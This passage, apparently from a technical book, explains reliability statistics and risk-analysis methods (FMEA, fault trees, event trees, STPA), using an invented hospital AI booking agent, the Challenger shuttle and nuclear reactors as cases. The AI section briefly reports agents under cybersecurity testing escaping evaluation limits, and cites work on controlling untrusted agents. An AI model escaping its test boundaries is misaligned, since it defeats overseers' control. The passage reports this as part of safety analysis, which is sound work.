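*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this formula to software development methods. If a method has succeeded on ten out of ten projects, its chance of success on the next is 11/12, which is far too low to trust the next product based on the method alone.

With a uniform prior on the whole booking agent, 299 clean bookings give a 95% probability that its reliability exceeds 0.99, nearly the same answer as the classical calculation. An analyst might instead give each of the 20 parts its own uniform prior. This choice is very pessimistic about the whole agent, even though it seems just as neutral. Each part has an expected reliability of one half, so before any test the agent's expected reliability is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 299 clean tests of every part, the analyst can be 95% sure only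 that the agent's reliability exceeds 0.91. Dividing the same agent into 40 parts, each with 299 clean tests, would lower that figure further.

One remedy is to choose the prior for the whole system and then split it among the parts. To get a uniform prior on the reliability R of a system of k parts, the analyst gives −ln r for each part a gamma distribution with shape 1/k and rate 1. The sum of the k values then has an exponential distribution with rate 1, as −ln R does when R is uniform. With 20 parts, each part has an expected reliability of 0.966 instead of 0.5, and 299 clean tests of each part lead to the same 0.99 as 299 clean tests of the whole system.

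Splitting the prior removes the dependence on how finely the analyst divides the system, but it adds no evidence about untested parts. Suppose each of the agent's eight tested parts has passed 299 tests. The agent's expected reliability is then 0.02% with separate uniform priors and 66% with the split prior. Both calculations use the same test record, so nearly all of the difference comes from what the analyst assumed about the other 12 parts.

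A better prior would use the record of similar parts used elsewhere, though Littlewood and Strigini warned that software engineers have no good measure of similarity. Failing that, the analyst can report the result under several defensible priors. If the release decision depends on which prior is used, the hospital needs more tests of those parts.

### One failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic suggests that aviation's target of one critical failure in a billion flight hours is not excessive. A system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

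Showing such a rate at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years for one copy of the system. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait for a single failure was 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extrapolating from a record of faults being found and fixed did not help either, because the last fault that engineers had to remove from one program would have taken about 340,000 years to find.

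The Bayesian calculation ends in the same place. For an assessor who starts from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that a system with t0 failure-free hours will run for another t hours as

t0 / (t0 + t)

The system has an even chance of running for the same length of time again. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of running for a billion more is one in a million. A more optimistic prior raises these chances, but only because the assessor assumed higher reliability before testing. In one example, an assessor who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that before the test starts.

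Engineers can use backups to get round this by testing each version to a modest level and multiplying the failure rates, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed how such testing could mislead a careful team. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. The team might then assume independence and calculate three joint failures in 100 million hours, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

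The obstacle is the number of tests, not hours, so it is smaller for systems that rarely have to act. A flight controller processes ten or more inputs a second, but a reactor's emergency shutdown system may go months without a demand. If a simulated demand takes a tenth of a second, three billion of them take about five weeks on a hundred computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the simulator and the program that checks the answers. A checker that can't recognize one kind of wrong answer will pass it however many tests the team runs.

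They also objected when readers credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because how much a team can show depends on the system and on the evidence it can collect. Their 1993 paper mentioned that British nuclear guidelines never assumed safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 demands without a failure can support. Plants that need more protection use separate safety systems.

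Aviation's software standard specifies good development practice but sets no probability of remaining errors, because no trusted way to estimate it could be found. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed. Some engineers have since used their argument to defend the standard, saying that nobody can be blamed for omitting an impossible demonstration. That is a fair defence of leaving out the number, but it gives no reason to believe that the software meets its reliability target.

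### Starting from the worst defensible belief

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program contains no faults at all, and won't say anything about how often it fails if it does contain some. Call the 90% θ, and call the unknown failure probability of a faulty program q. After n clean uses, the probability that the next m are also clean is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

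[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The worst case is a moderate q, because a large q would probably have made the program fail already, and with a tiny q the program would probably survive the next m uses too. When m equals n, the worst case gives a 97.4% chance of another run without failure, whereas an assessor starting from ignorance would get only about 50%. When m is ten times n, the chances are 92.7% and about 9%.

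These figures suit a gradual release, in which each period of operation without failures justifies a somewhat larger one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that formalizes this approach for driverless cars as "confidence bootstrapping". It also describes methods for applying evidence from one software version to the next.

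The method helps less with a claim about the failure rate itself. To be 95% confident that the program fails less than once in a billion uses, the same assessor would still need about 750 million uses without a failure under the worst-case prior. That is a quarter of the classical requirement, but hardly practical for most systems.

The result also depends on the assessor's 90% figure. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that careful development and verification naturally support the claim that a program is free of faults, and only indirectly support a particular failure rate. But they found that the industry had collected little data on how often such practices succeed. Without that data, the 90% is hard to distinguish from a guess.

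### Proving parts and joining the proofs

A formal proof can rule out a failure for every input a part could receive. No number of passing tests can do this, because tests only sample the inputs. For example, an engineer might use a mathematical description of the booking agent's permission service to prove that the service never opens one patient's record for another patient. If the proof is correct and the description matches the real service, that failure can't happen.

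Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that people and proof software make mistakes, and that a proof is always about a description of the product and its surroundings. They thought better tools would greatly reduce the first problem but not the second. By 2011 they judged that tools had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

Proofs of separate parts also don't add up to a proof of the system, because each part relies on conditions that others must supply. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this by giving every part a contract, which states what the part guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. Part of the booking agent might have these contracts:

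| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | The patient enters their own code | It returns that patient's number |
| Permission service | The patient number is right | It opens only that patient's record |
| Calendar connector | The time is in UTC and the record is the right one | It books that slot for that patient |

The engineer combines the proofs by showing that each assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from a stated assumption about the outside world. This avoids having to analyze the inner workings of all the parts together. It also checks the connections between parts, which tests of individual parts miss. The check would expose the time-zone fault, because a guarantee to send London time does not satisfy another part's assumption that it will receive UTC.

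Contracts that depend on each other in a circle can all hold even when the parts are wrong. Suppose the calendar shows correct slots as long as the connector sends correct updates, and the connector sends correct updates as long as the calendar shows correct slots. If both parts are wrong from the start, neither breaks its contract. Engineers can avoid this by proving that the system starts in a correct state, and that each part keeps its guarantee at the next step if its assumptions have held at every step so far.

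A finished proof leaves only its assumptions about the outside world to check. Littlewood and Strigini suggest conservatively counting the system as failing whenever an assumption fails. If a proof rests on five assumptions, each of which fails in at most one use in 1,000, the system fails in at most five uses in 1,000, whether or not the assumptions fail independently. Testing can then concentrate on the assumptions. In the hospital, one such assumption would be that the calendar shows the clinic's real availability.

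Johnson and Butler's NASA paper *Design for Validation* argues that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed to suit it, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of parts with simple interactions. A language model is a poor candidate for formal verification because nobody can write down exactly what it should reply to every request. In the booking agent, proof is probably more useful for the permission service and the other parts that limit what the model can do.

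### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the failure-free test to calculate how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a test, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the safety of these cars before their release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that accurate measurement might be impossible until large numbers of the cars were already on the road.

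Ten years later, one company has roughly reached that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in about the first week of July.

Federal data for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death over these miles, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to count it because the human figure of 1.09 includes deaths of every kind.

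With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. One death in 271 million miles is a rate of 0.37 per 100 million, about a third of the human rate, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1.75, well above the human rate. Any further deaths in the record since 2019 would raise both Waymo's rate and its upper limit. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

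Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clear result, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. The second figure amounts to 55 fewer crashes, or about three instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, so any serious doubt is about the human benchmark. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that Waymo made the calculation itself, that it leaves out freeways, and that the cities involved have almost no snow. The comparison also can't adjust for some differences, such as the time of day.

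An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general finding on a smaller set of about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Results differed between cities, and Clubic reports that in Austin the Waymo crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

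Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, but this assumes that driverless cars' crashes are about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes, or less likely. The cars could fail in rare ways that human drivers don't. The software has also changed since 2019, while the failure-free formula applies to a single system that doesn't change. To count the early miles towards the current version, an analyst has to assume that the updates didn't make the cars worse.

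The record also covers only particular operating conditions, and a car can leave them by mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Miles driven on city streets are poor evidence about what happens when a car stops on a freeway, and in this case the routing that should have kept the car off the freeway failed.

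## Finding the ways a system can fail before it is used

Before any road testing, an engineer could have asked where a routing error might send a driverless car and thought of the freeway. Engineers have several methods for asking such questions in a fixed order, so that they overlook as little as possible. These methods cover only the failures that somebody thinks of, and the histories of reactors and rockets give some idea of how many failures people miss.

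The hospital's booking agent can illustrate each method. The accident to prevent is an unauthorized cancellation, in which the agent cancels an appointment the patient still wants. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

### Working up from each part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with a list of the parts. For each part, the analyst writes down the ways it could fail, what might cause each failure, what it would do to the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. Some of the booking agent's rows might look like this:

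| Part | How it fails | Effect on the system | How staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads "I may be late" as a request to cancel | Asks to cancel a wanted appointment | Monitor flags the request |
| Identity service | Returns another patient's number | Agent cancels the other patient's appointment | Other patient complains |
| Permission service | Approves a request it should refuse | None, unless another part makes a bad request | Weekly check of the logs |
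| Calendar connector | Cancels the wrong slot | A patient loses a slot after every check has passed | Patient arrives and has no appointment |

Twenty parts with five failures each make a hundred rows, so the analyst has to rank them. Many firms score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. This can rank a minor failure above a serious one. A late text reminder with scores of 3, 6 and 4 gets 72, while a silently cancelled scan with scores of 9, 2 and 3 gets 54.

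NASA ranked the Space Shuttle's parts by the worst effect their failure could have, not by how likely they were to fail. According to the National Academies, an item whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew was Criticality 1, or 1R if it had a backup. NASA listed the critical items with a written reason for keeping each one, and had to waive its own policy to fly with them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that the risk assessments for the Shuttle as a whole gave no probabilities, though some subsystems had them.

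FMEA also considers one failure at a time. The permission service's row lists the effect of a failure as "none", which is true only if the model makes no bad request while the service is failing.

### Working down from the accident

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the accident and identifies the events that could cause it, then does the same for each of those events until reaching ones whose probability can be estimated. Any one of the events under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while all the events under an AND gate must happen.

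The hospital could lose an appointment because the calendar connector cancels the wrong slot, after all the checks. Otherwise, three things must go wrong together. A bad request must arise from an error in the model, the retrieval index or the identity service. The permission service must approve it, either through its own fault or because the identity service has given it the wrong patient's number. The monitor must then miss it. With each part's name standing for its failure, the tree is

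connector OR [(model OR index OR identity) AND (permission OR identity) AND monitor]

Multiplying out the brackets gives every combination of failures that causes the accident. Some are redundant. For example, "model AND identity AND monitor" includes the model failure unnecessarily, because the identity and monitor failures are enough alone. Removing the redundant combinations leaves four minimal cuts. Suppose that, per request, the model fails with probability 0.002, the index 0.001, the identity service 0.0001 and the connector 0.000002. Suppose also that the permission service wrongly approves 1% of bad requests through its own fault, and the monitor misses 10%.

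| Minimal cut | Calculation | Accidents per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and monitor | 0.0001 × 0.1 | 10 |
| Model, permission and monitor | 0.002 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 2 |
| Connector alone | 0.000002 | 2 |
| Index, permission and monitor | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 |

The total is about 15 accidents per million requests, or 5.5 a year at 1,000 requests a day. The model makes twenty times as many errors as the identity service, but a perfect model would prevent only 2 of those 15, while a perfect identity service would prevent 10, because its error creates the bad request and also gets it past the permission check.

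An analyst who overlooked this double role might calculate each bracket separately and multiply the results, which would give about 3 accidents per million, plus the connector's 2, instead of 15. The tree must also account for shared causes. If the monitor runs on the same language model as the agent, it may miss exactly the requests that the agent gets wrong, so the tree needs an extra event for this shared failure.

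### Following an error through the barriers

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. Suppose the model makes a bad cancellation request, which at these rates happens 730 times a year. The permission service and the monitor each have a chance to stop it. If both fail, the patient receives a text message about the cancellation, and 80% of patients call in time for staff to restore the slot.

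| Outcome | Share of bad requests | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permission service refuses | 0.99 | 723 |
| Permission service approves, monitor stops the request | 0.009 | 6.6 |
| Both fail, patient calls and staff restore the slot | 0.0008 | 0.6 |
| Both fail and the patient loses the slot | 0.0002 | 0.15 |

The event tree distinguishes a nuisance from a missed scan, which the fault tree counts as the same accident. The event tree's probabilities are conditional, so they change with the starting event. For example, the identity service makes only about 37 errors a year, but the permission service approves all of the affected requests. With the same monitor and text messages in place, these errors cause patients to miss 0.7 appointments a year, five times as many as the model's errors do.

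### Putting the pieces together

Probabilistic risk assessment combines these methods to answer three questions. The NASA presentation *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process* lists them as what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Analysts draw an event tree for each starting event, use fault trees to find the probability that each barrier fails, and use a separate model to estimate the harm from each outcome. They then add up the risks from all the outcomes to get the total risk.

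Every input is uncertain, so careful analysts give each one a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the whole set of trees, and repeats this thousands of times to find the range of the answer. For a single minimal cut, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the identity service's error rate could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, and the monitor's miss rate three times higher or lower. If both follow the lognormal distribution that analysts commonly use and the two estimates err independently, the combined factor k satisfies

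ln k = √[(ln 10)² + (ln 3)²]

which makes k about 13. The central estimate for this cut was 10 accidents per million requests, or 3.7 a year. The range runs from one every three or four years to nearly one a week. A hospital that sees only the central figure doesn't learn this.

### The first reactor study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full-scale assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led a team of about 60 people, who spent three years and about four million dollars on it. Commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which could show only that the rate of core melts was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team combined failure rates for pumps, pipes, valves and operators to estimate a rate of 1 in 20,000, and put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities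 at a factor of about five either way. They conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

The Union of Concerned Scientists soon disputed the study's reassuring conclusion in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study's executive summary. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was greater than the study had stated.

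Some of the errors made the risk estimate too low, and others made it too high. Rasmussen's team had treated common causes of failure inadequately, and the reviewers did not believe that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had also left out operators' ability to improvise their way out of trouble, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which made the estimate too high. The reviewers also considered it impossible in principle to construct a complete set of trees. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below what experience alone could show.

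In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable, though it still wanted its staff to use the method more (Lewis, 1979). That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

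The study had anticipated the accident only in part. Its analysts had ranked small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error among the important sources of risk, and the review group had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. But the analysts had left out the poor control-room instruments that misled the operators, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

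Benjamin and colleagues also checked the predicted rate of 1 core-melt accident in 20,000 reactor-years. They counted three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two came within 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. Three accidents are a small sample, but if the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of seeing at least three would be only about 4%. Counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately would make the observed rate higher. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, because his team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design.

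Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average core-melt rate was most likely 12 times too high, which would put the rate near 1 in 240,000. The later accidents make that hard to believe, at least for the world's reactors as a whole. But the paper also agreed with the review group that the error bars were much too narrow, and on that point the critics seem to have been right. When the NRC produced an updated study in the 1980s, its staff set up a special committee to review it. The NRC says probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major part in American reactor regulation, alongside engineering judgment.

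### What NASA believed about the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

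The managers' claims already conflicted with flight history. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights and great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the figures came from unmanned rockets, and that on a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

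Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail were just as far apart. NASA's managers again claimed 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made a rough estimate from the test record. In 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half. If the next 250,000 seconds brought just one new kind of failure, that would be one failure in 500 engine flights of 500 seconds each. He put the engines' chance of ruining a mission at 1 in 500 or more, even before adding the problems NASA already knew about.

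Feynman also described how NASA had come to accept signs of trouble. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring through a third of its radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring had to lose a whole radius before it failed in a test, but the designers had not expected any erosion. He argued that if a new bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor at all. The original rule for the engine's turbine blades required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify, but NASA eventually allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, even though engineers had already found cracks at that point.

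The 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence of safety, because they established with 95% confidence only that the risk of loss was below about 1 in 8 per flight. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

### What the risk had been

After 30 years of Shuttle flights, NASA estimated how dangerous the early ones had been. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the latest risk model, which included what engineers had learned from both fatal accidents, to the Shuttle as it stood at earlier dates. Orr (2015) reports that the estimated chance of losing the crew and vehicle was 1 in 12 on the first flight, in 1981, and 1 in 90 by STS-133, one of the last, in 2011.

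The risk fell in steps. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody was dealing with the main dangers. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the risk fell by about 40% after Challenger. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. After that change, more debris hit the Shuttle. In 2003 a piece of foam broke Columbia's wing, killing the crew, and the changes that followed reduced the risk by about 35%.

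| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| Managers in 1986, as Feynman reported | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins's forecast | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Limited risk assessment of 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Engineers in 1986, as Feynman reported | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax's forecast | 1 in 35 |
| Hamlin's reconstruction of the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual losses | 2 in 135 flights |

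Even the pessimists apparently underestimated the risk of the early flights. But the reconstruction is itself a calculation, made with knowledge of which parts later failed. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the Shuttle would have had only a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so either NASA was lucky or the reconstruction somewhat overstates the risk.

### Allowing for risks nobody has counted

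Benjamin and colleagues used the reconstruction to estimate how much risk a thorough assessment would have missed. They recalculated the early risk as if neither accident had happened, using lower values for debris strikes and booster failure. Before the 25th flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found, and before the 87th it was about three times. They call the difference "unknown or underappreciated" risk, since engineers had seen both the eroded O-rings and the loose foam but misjudged how much they mattered.

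They also looked for the same effect in other systems:

| System, early in its use | Actual risk divided by risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 |
| American Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| American Delta rocket | about 1 |

Delta did well because it was developed from the Thor rocket, which had failed on 5 of its 10 flights in its first year and had exposed most of the faults by then. On all the launch vehicles, the total risk halved about every 40 flights early on. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to a policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared.

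They suggest adding a margin to any calculated risk. For a new system built without haste or novel technology, the margin should equal the calculated risk, doubling the total. It should be four times the calculated risk for a system that combines new technology with serious time pressure, and whose managers care about cost or schedule as much as safety. Extreme haste could justify a margin of nine times the calculated risk. A system needs no margin after at least 125 uses if its failure rate has clearly levelled off. If the booking agent belongs in the fourfold group, its calculated risk of 15 unauthorized cancellations per million requests rises to 75, or 27 a year.

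The margins are based on a few programs, mostly in spaceflight. For the older rockets, Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the later flight record, so they may have counted some ordinary design improvements as discoveries of unknown risks. One of these researchers also chose the values that determine the Shuttle's factor of five. A margin of four is still easier to defend than a margin of zero, which is what a hospital uses if it accepts the fault tree's estimate without adjusting it.

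### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with Knight, objects that these methods look for the wrong thing. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in complex systems often arise from interactions between parts that all meet their specifications. More reliable parts would not prevent such accidents.

One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could only identify the most probable cause. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the movement probably produced a brief false signal, as legs of this design did in tests. The software stored the signal. At 40 metres it began checking for touchdown, found the stored signal and shut down the engines, and the lander fell the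 rest of the way. Engineers knew the sensors could produce false signals, but the software requirements did not mention this, and the programmers had followed the requirements.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. Its four steps, applied to the booking agent, go like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is a patient going without care. The hazard is a calendar that no longer holds an appointment the patient still wants.
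2. **Draw the control structure.** Patients and receptionists instruct the agent, the agent instructs the calendar through the connector, and information comes back through the calendar and text messages. The analyst also notes what each controller takes to be true about the calendar.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An instruction can be dangerous if a controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Cancelling an old appointment before securing the new one is an instruction in the wrong order.
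4. **Work out how each could happen.** A patient asks to move a scan from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent cancels Tuesday, but a receptionist fills the Thursday slot a second before the agent can book it.

Every part works in this case, but the patient ends up with no appointment. The identity service has the right patient, the permission service correctly approves the change, and the monitor registers an ordinary cancellation. None of the fault tree's four minimal cuts covers this failure. Booking the new slot before cancelling the old one prevents it, and that change takes almost no work if somebody thinks of it before release.

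A fault tree can contain any event, including a receptionist taking a slot at the wrong moment. An engineer who started a tree with "the engines stop too early" could have written "false touchdown signal" underneath. But nothing in the fault tree method specifically prompts the engineer to add that event, while STPA requires the analyst to consider timing and order for every instruction. Benjamin and colleagues concede that risk assessments built from failure scenarios usually miss complex interactions inside a system. They would keep the calculation and add a margin for what it leaves out.

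The analysts have a stronger case on priorities, because STPA gives no probabilities and a hospital that finds 200 ways to lose an appointment can't fix them all before Monday. Lewis and colleagues thought that even rough upper and lower limits were useful if analysts stated them honestly. Leveson answers that nobody has a sound basis for the probability of a design mistake in software, so the number may only make a guess look more reliable than it is. Both objections seem right, but the methods are compatible. The hospital can use STPA to look for scenarios and then calculate probabilities only for those for which it has failure data.

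### Attempts with AI

So far, adapting these methods to AI has mainly produced lists of failures and procedures for finding them. Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA in a table of 12 failure modes, with causes, warning signs and controls for each. An unauthorized cancellation would fall under "unsafe actions". The causes they list include unclear instructions, excessive permissions and a mistaken target, and the controls include narrower permissions, a separate check that the agent can't override, human confirmation, and rollback.

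The table also has a row for agents that escape the limits of a safety evaluation. Pan and colleagues cite real cases in which agents under cybersecurity testing reached outside systems. The row will help the next team, but as with the Shuttle's foam, people took the danger seriously enough only after something had gone wrong.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, consider several AI agents working together inside one organization. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", which is close to Leveson's argument. Their six failure modes include agents built on similar models failing on the same inputs, and agents reinforcing each other's errors instead of checking them. To find out how likely these failures are, they recommend simulations, records from actual use,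 deliberate attacks and tests that gradually increase exposure to harm. They leave each organization to judge how severe the consequences would be and decide what to do about them.

Researchers have also tried applying STPA and probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems. Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied Leveson's steps to a published plan for controlling an untrusted AI agent, and reported causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure in which assessors assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence. Most of the available evidence probably can't support estimates more precise than broad bands.

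Estimating accident rates more accurately would require better records. Pan and colleagues use reports of AI incidents to classify causes but refuse to calculate failure rates from them, because the reports rarely include how many tasks the systems completed without trouble. Rocket engineers knew there had been 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Without a similar total of the tasks AI agents have attempted, nobody can check a calculated accident rate against experience or estimate how large a margin it needs.

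## Readiness levels and reviews before launch

The failure rates needed for a fault tree are unknown for much new technology, but NASA's managers still have to decide which parts to develop, build and fly. They rely on two cruder tools, readiness levels and readiness reviews. A level grades how far a part has come from an idea to a working product. A review is a formal meeting to check evidence against set criteria before a project may go on to its next stage.

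### Technology Readiness Levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first scale in 1974. According to NASA, it had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989, and the agency adopted a nine-level scale in the 1990s. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, described the nine levels in a white paper, roughly as follows:

| Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principle |
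| 2 | Someone has worked out a practical use for it |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments show that the critical function can work |
| 4 | The basic components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | The components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype of the system or subsystem works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in space |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its qualification tests |
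| 9 | The finished system has worked on real missions |

As a part moves up from level 4, the item tested becomes more like the final product and the test conditions more like real use. A "relevant environment" reproduces the stresses that matter to the part, as a vacuum chamber does for a radiator. In Mankins's example of a level 4 test, reproduced by National Academies Press, engineers try a new aircraft control method on a laboratory bench with simulated inputs.

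A readiness level applies to a part in a particular design and setting. NASA's article *technology readiness levels demystified* (2010) gives the example of the Space Shuttle's fuel cells, which were at level 9. If an engineer proposed a major improvement, the new design would start at level 1 while the old one stayed at 9. Under NASA's handbook for systems engineers, flight-proven hardware drops to level 5, at least at first, if it goes into a different design or environment. By the same reasoning, a calendar connector that has worked for years in another hospital is at level 9 there and perhaps level 5 in the hospital about to install it.

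The readiness scale grades how realistic a part's testing has been, not how reliable the part is. A part can reach level 9 after one successful mission, but one success shows only that its reliability is at least 0.05, at 95% confidence. The booster joint design that failed and destroyed Challenger had already flown on 24 missions.

### Whether immature technology causes overruns

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, uses the levels to judge whether the Pentagon starts programs too early. GAO's *Appendix VIII* notes that some organizations have tailored the definitions to their own products, so a level 6 at one agency may not match a level 6 at another.

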